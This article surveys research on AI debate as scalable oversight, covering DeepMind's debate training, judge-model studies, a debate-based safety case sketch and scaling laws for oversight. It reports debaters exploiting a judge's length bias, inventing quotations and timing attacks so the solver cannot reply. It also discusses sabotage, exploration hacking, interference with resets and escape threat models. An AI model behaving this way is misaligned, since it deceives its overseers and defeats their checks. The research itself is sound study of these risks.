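These results depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In early runs without one, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased toward long answers, and Bob had learned to exploit this. The researchers then limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized him for going over. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

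Choosing that limit was a human judgment, and it mattered far more than any single verdict. People could have noticed part of the problem without an answer key, since a critic who wins nearly every debate is suspicious unless nearly every solution is wrong. But if Bob wins 40% of the time, the win rate alone doesn't show whether he is finding real errors or bluffing. The DeepMind team could find out by checking the right answers. Without an answer key, developers who train a model to review city budgets would have to reuse a limit set on math problems or have people study a sample of the debates.

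The limit also has a cost. If a subtle error takes 300 words to explain, Bob can't explain it.

The limit also didn't make Bob honest. His instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when Alice lost. Late in training he rarely conceded, and he raised quibbles such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. They tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a motivated defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, but admit that his capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws don't inspire confidence.

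Bob also had trouble persuading the judge of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to reward him whenever the judge reached the right verdict. He improved only slowly, even though another test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

Two other rule changes failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Both had seemed likely to help the judge, so designers probably can't choose good rules by intuition alone.

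### Better answers from a worse judge

The $250 experiment was less reassuring. The team trained smaller, openly available models on easier mathematics problems, again with a weaker model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, and it did better with a critic than without one. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

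A solver can improve while its judge gets worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects 90% of correct solutions, but they still earn five times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Correct solutions would lose this advantage if the critic's bluffs worked equally well against correct and wrong solutions. Even with the advantage, the judge's verdicts are of little use for checking answers by debate after training.

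The results come from a single run of each setup, so they don't show how common this pattern is. The DeepMind researchers attribute some of the difference from their own results to the other team's starting model, which could already solve most of the problems. They think this led the team to restrict how much the model could reason.

The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring the ones that did best with the judge. On programming and formal proof problems, favoring the solutions the judge rated highest could make the solver less accurate, and adding a critic reduced this loss of accuracy. But choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference.

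In the DeepMind team's early runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Alice may need a long training run to discover what a fixed critic misses, and picking among 50 solutions may be too weak a test to reveal those gaps. If an untrained critic were enough, developers could avoid teaching a model to bluff.

### When a critic helps a judge model

Before training against a judge, developers can test whether critiques improve its verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge saw the problem and the whole exchange. In the comparison condition, the judge heard from only the solver, which defended its own answer.

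Each score in the table below averages the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution.

| Debater / judge | Score without critic | Score with critic | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 76.6 | 90.6 | 88% | 91% |
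| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2 | 83.3 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 77.7 | 79.1 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 74.1 | 73.9 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarized what it had read. Both conditions were missing from the same two pairs, so five pairs aren't enough to tell which one matters more. The researchers suggest testing for both before using debate to provide rewards, but people can run those tests only on problems with known answers.

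One critique produced the whole benefit, and further rebuttals changed almost nothing. The DeepMind team did find that a rebuttal from Alice helped when they weakened the judge, but its debaters were training to win.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and counted debate as helpful in five of eight tests. One of the five is doubtful, because the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 on mathematics when it saw only the solution, 68.2 when the solver also defended it, and 74.6 with a full debate. In this test, the critic seems mainly to have undone the harm from the solver's argument.

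Further analysis by Elasky and colleagues also suggests that the judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's assessment without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution itself.

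Simply following the critic's verdict works well for a judge if the critic is sincere. In these experiments the critic was free to agree with the solver and had not been trained to win, so one commenter called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. A judge that simply followed a critic trained to win, like Bob, would reject nearly everything.

### Letting the debaters resolve the dispute

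Another way to help a weak judge is to have the debaters narrow their disagreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. In each of up to five rounds, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The study used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right.

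| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Each model explains its answer separately | 57.0% |
| Models look for the crux | 62.1% |

Debate did about as well as a coin toss between the two answers. With the crux method, the judge rarely had to decide a question, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When they did, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The method therefore didn't succeed by giving the judge an easier question, and its accuracy mostly shows how often discussion leads two models to agree on the right answer. The better model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model that was could have done slightly better than the crux method by always trusting it.

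The benefit also depended on the models. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, separate explanations gave 59.3% accuracy and the crux method gave 56.5%. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than the crux method.

Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest, and warn that two models may agree on a wrong answer. Training could make this more likely if it rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer. Neither would then gain by pointing out a mistake the judge had missed, as an opponent in a debate would.

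### Model judges compared with people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people became more accurate after reading a debate, but most model judges didn't. Among models that had no assigned view of the topic, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

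Still, people scored 57.6% as judges after the debate, far below GPT-5.2. The leading models probably knew many of the facts from their training, which left them little room to improve. Gemma's result is more worrying because it shows that a debate can lead a weak judge to abandon correct answers. The strong models' advantage would shrink on new questions whose answers aren't in their training data.

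Using several model judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 1,000 items, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $r$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

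independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with an estimated 94% if the judges had made their mistakes independently. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and it beat the panel on two similar sets of questions. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. For independent judges, that figure would be about 0.02%, so agreement among models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

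Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli didn't test debates, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Repeated votes by one model, like the eight in the DeepMind experiment, are probably even less independent than votes by different models.

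Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as the model panel. The estimate favors people because it draws their votes from the same answers that determine what counts as correct. It also treats people as interchangeable, although real groups may share beliefs.

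## Whether a judge of fixed ability can oversee ever stronger systems

AI systems get more capable every few months but people don't, so if stronger debaters always required a better judge, people would eventually be useless as judges. Supporters of debate hope that a judge of fixed ability can oversee stronger debaters, much as a beginner can referee a game of Go between champions because counting the score gets no harder when the players improve.

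That hope depends on four premises:

1. People judge well enough for debate to correct their mistakes instead of magnifying them.
2. Stronger debaters don't make the leaf claims harder to judge.
3. Added strength helps the honest debater at least as much as the dishonest one.
4. Training leads the debaters to the honest strategy.

If all four hold at every level of ability, the judge can stay the same while the debaters improve without limit.

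### A minimum ability for judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It improves the judgment of a judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will get debates full of it. They suggest that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

Training could make such a threshold sharp. Suppose a judge sides with the honest debater in 55% of disputes about statistics. Honesty then earns more reward than lying, so training gradually makes the debaters honest in these disputes. If the figure is 45% instead, the same training makes them dishonest.

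The example also shows why there may be no single threshold. The same judge might be right 90% of the time about software versions and 45% about statistics. Irving and Askell call their model "only intuition" and say it is unclear whether people are above the threshold. They add that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would be inadequate for many of them.

The best reason for optimism is that developers can choose and train their judges. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges" like the amateurs in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or two. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, while judges will also face questions without known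 answers. Researchers can select judges only on questions with known answers, and have to hope that the skill carries over to the others.

The rules of the debate may matter as much as the judge. In an informal debate between two experts at OpenAI, a layperson who was present throughout picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate, about quantum computers, a judge could ask questions at every stage, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert. Two debates on different topics prove little, but they suggest that the ability a judge needs depends partly on the rules.

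Experiments with judge models give mixed support to the idea of a threshold. When Jiang and colleagues had two models look for the crux of their disagreement instead of debating, the weakest judges gained 6.3 percentage points on average, while two stronger groups lost 3.7 and 2.8 points. Stronger judges seem to benefit more from conflict between the models. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge's raw ability didn't predict whether a critic would help. Whether the judge checked the critic's claims seemed to matter more.

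### Whether the last question gets harder

In the software debate, the judge's last task was to look up which version of a library was running. A far more capable debater can't make the version number harder to read, and it might reach an equally easy question sooner.

A judge of fixed ability can oversee ever stronger AI systems when the systems' reasons break down into things that people can check. Whether they do may depend on where the systems' advantage over people comes from. The complexity theorems assume that AI systems are better than people at computation. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the advantage is more likely to lie in what the systems have learned about the world. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That problem looks intractable in general, but AlphaFold has probably learned something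 about the cases that occur in nature.

Shah and colleagues also cite AlphaFold and warn that some of an AI's reasons may come from statistical patterns that nobody can describe briefly. An argument from such a system might end with "Proteins with this pattern usually fold this way." A person can understand the sentence but can't judge it without an experiment or very many examples.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that debate has mainly helped judges when the debaters had more information. This benefit may not extend to stronger AI systems, even if their main advantage is knowledge. The debaters in those experiments could quote the decisive passage from a hidden story, but an AI system that relies on a pattern learned from millions of proteins has no comparable passage to show the judge.

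### Whether strength favors honesty

According to Shah and colleagues, debate succeeds only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one without getting caught. One reason to expect this is that the debaters are usually copies of one model, so neither is cleverer. Another is that the liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the honest debater needs to find only one flaw. This advantage has been proved for doubly-efficient debate.

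The theorem requires an argument short enough to write out. In longer arguments, a stronger liar may be able to hide a flaw that an equally strong opponent can't find. Experiments so far show both sides improving. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to critique. Persuasive skill doesn't settle which side gains more, since either debater can use it.

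### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Even if honesty is the best strategy, the debaters have to discover that it is. Lechner and colleagues model this as a learning problem. In each round, the debaters get a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the judge's verdict. They don't know the judge's standards and never see the correct answer.

In some of these problems, debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can't learn at all if they oppose each other. One plausible reason is that a debater who only wants to win may never make the argument that would reveal the judge's standards.

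Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than wrong labels in ordinary training. For any number $d$ greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong, every learner's number of mistakes is at least proportional to $dk$. When a system learns directly from labels, $k$ wrong labels lead to only about $k$ mistakes plus some smaller terms. With debate, the system's error rate may never fall as low as the judge's.

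These are worst cases, and language models start out with a lot of information about how people judge arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training with a critic kept the solver accurate but didn't make the critic honest. Training can therefore produce good answers without leading both debaters to the honest strategy.

### A sketch of a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

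In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. To rule it out, the developers have to defend four claims:

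1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ during use, because training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim that good play in debate leads to correct answers depends on human judgment. Nobody can check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called $M$. This procedure writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide at the end of every branch. The developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same results as $M$ and that $M$ is nearly always right.

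$M$ can be right only if its judges are, so the sketch requires "good human input". People's systematic errors have to be limited, and the model that imitates people has to add few of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but people might do worse in other fields. On questions without known answers, developers could look for familiar biases but would miss unfamiliar ones. They also don't know how low the error rate needs to be. To make the task easier, the sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, not value judgments.

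#### Why the stakes have to be low

Buhl and colleagues accept that some errors will remain, so they need a setting in which a few errors do little damage. They use Paul Christiano's definition of such a setting, which requires $\rho k$ to be small compared with everything at stake, where $\rho$ is the most damage one decision can do and $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before the developers retrain it. An agent that can waste at most $1,000 per decision and gets retrained every 100 decisions can waste up to $100,000 before training corrects it. A large company can afford that. But if one decision could let the agent copy itself out of the datacenter, the developers might never get to retrain it.

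The sketch therefore counts how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and a convincing fake result needs 50 bad actions. The agent would make about ten errors per run, too few to fake the result. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and made 1,000 errors in the hundredth would have the same average error rate.

To account for this kind of danger, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and they rely on the resets to keep one run from building on another. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model. As a further check, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debates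 would catch flaws that judges sometimes miss, but not flaws they always miss.

In a high-stakes setting, training the system while it is in use comes too late, so the developers would need to know in advance that it won't behave differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the system takes them, but aren't confident that this would be enough.

#### What the sketch leaves unproved

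The largest gap concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. They also leave the space for evidence of stable decompositions blank, and warn that turning an AI's learned intuitions into explicit arguments might take enormous trees of claims. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

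*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how researchers write alignment safety cases in general. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case helps engineers consider hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. The criticism only partly applies to this sketch, because training and monitoring continue during use. But it is still a reason to ask early which human misjudgments could do serious harm, instead of only estimating an overall error rate at the end.

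### Oversight in four games

The sketch assumes that the system is only slightly superhuman. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. Language models played both roles, and no people took part.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model also got separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

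$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The table's last column gives the estimated chance of success when the system to be overseen has a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer does | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
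| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden malicious behavior in a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

Estimated success generally falls as the gap between the overseer and the system grows, though in debate it levels off at about 50%. Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

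Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from lines fitted to the ratings, not from measured win rates. They allowed oversight to proceed in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. Crossing a gap of 400 in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. The percentages in the table use whichever number of steps works best.

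The ratings themselves give more support to the idea of a fixed judge. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at fooling judges. The low success rate in debate therefore probably comes mostly from weak judges who were already close to guessing. But the models played their roles from prompts alone, and debaters trained against a particular judge might be much better at fooling it.

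Even a high success rate may not be enough. Engels and colleagues point out that if oversight has to succeed repeatedly and one failure means permanent loss of control, the risks add up. With a 90% chance of success for each new generation of AI, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure is 48%.

### What an ability rating leaves out

Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. A single rating also doesn't show differences between skills. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* predicts that the gap between people and superhuman AI will include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. A debater could be 400 points ahead because it knows more chemistry or because it is more persuasive, and the two cases pose different problems.

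Two judges with the same rating can also differ in how many systematic errors they make, and so in how easily a debater can exploit them. The rating also doesn't cover the judge's tools, the time available or the rules of the debate, and a rule can matter a lot, as the word limit did in the DeepMind experiment.

People are also hard to place on the scale. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* notes that some biases of language models resemble human ones and others don't, so a person won't necessarily fail where a similarly rated model does. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

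### How far the main proposals go

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later and doesn't claim that people can oversee arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps, so researchers can test and fix their methods as capabilities grow.

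Shah and colleagues want to keep people involved but would delegate some judgments to AI as trust in it grows. They suggest using the previous generation of AI, once people have aligned it, to judge the next. The judge's ability then isn't fixed, but an undetected fault in one generation could affect how it judges its successor. If people turn out to be biased even on simple questions, Shah and colleagues would try to model the bias and correct for it. In case oversight fails, they also plan to use access controls and monitoring to limit the damage from a misaligned system. DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment continued this work by testing whether a weak judge stays reliable during training.

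In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that every stage of alignment training depends on human judgments, which researchers have studied surprisingly little. They list five bottlenecks: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and checks that require expertise people lack. The paper isn't a rejection of debate, since Buhl and Irving helped write it. Voudouris and colleagues want to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable when AI systems work beyond unaided human expertise. More attention to the judges could make them more accurate, but it wouldn't show that they can improve as fast as the debaters.

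*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is more pessimistic. It argues that people make systematic errors when judging some research, and that alignment research will probably become even harder to supervise. Its evidence comes partly from the history of science, where whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. Science has mostly recovered from such mistakes, but less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, a developer who believes an overly optimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

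The paper doesn't say how capable an AI must be before human judgment fails. In its historical examples, scientists rejected good ideas without facing a superhuman debater. This suggests that on some questions, people may not judge well enough to oversee an AI of any strength.
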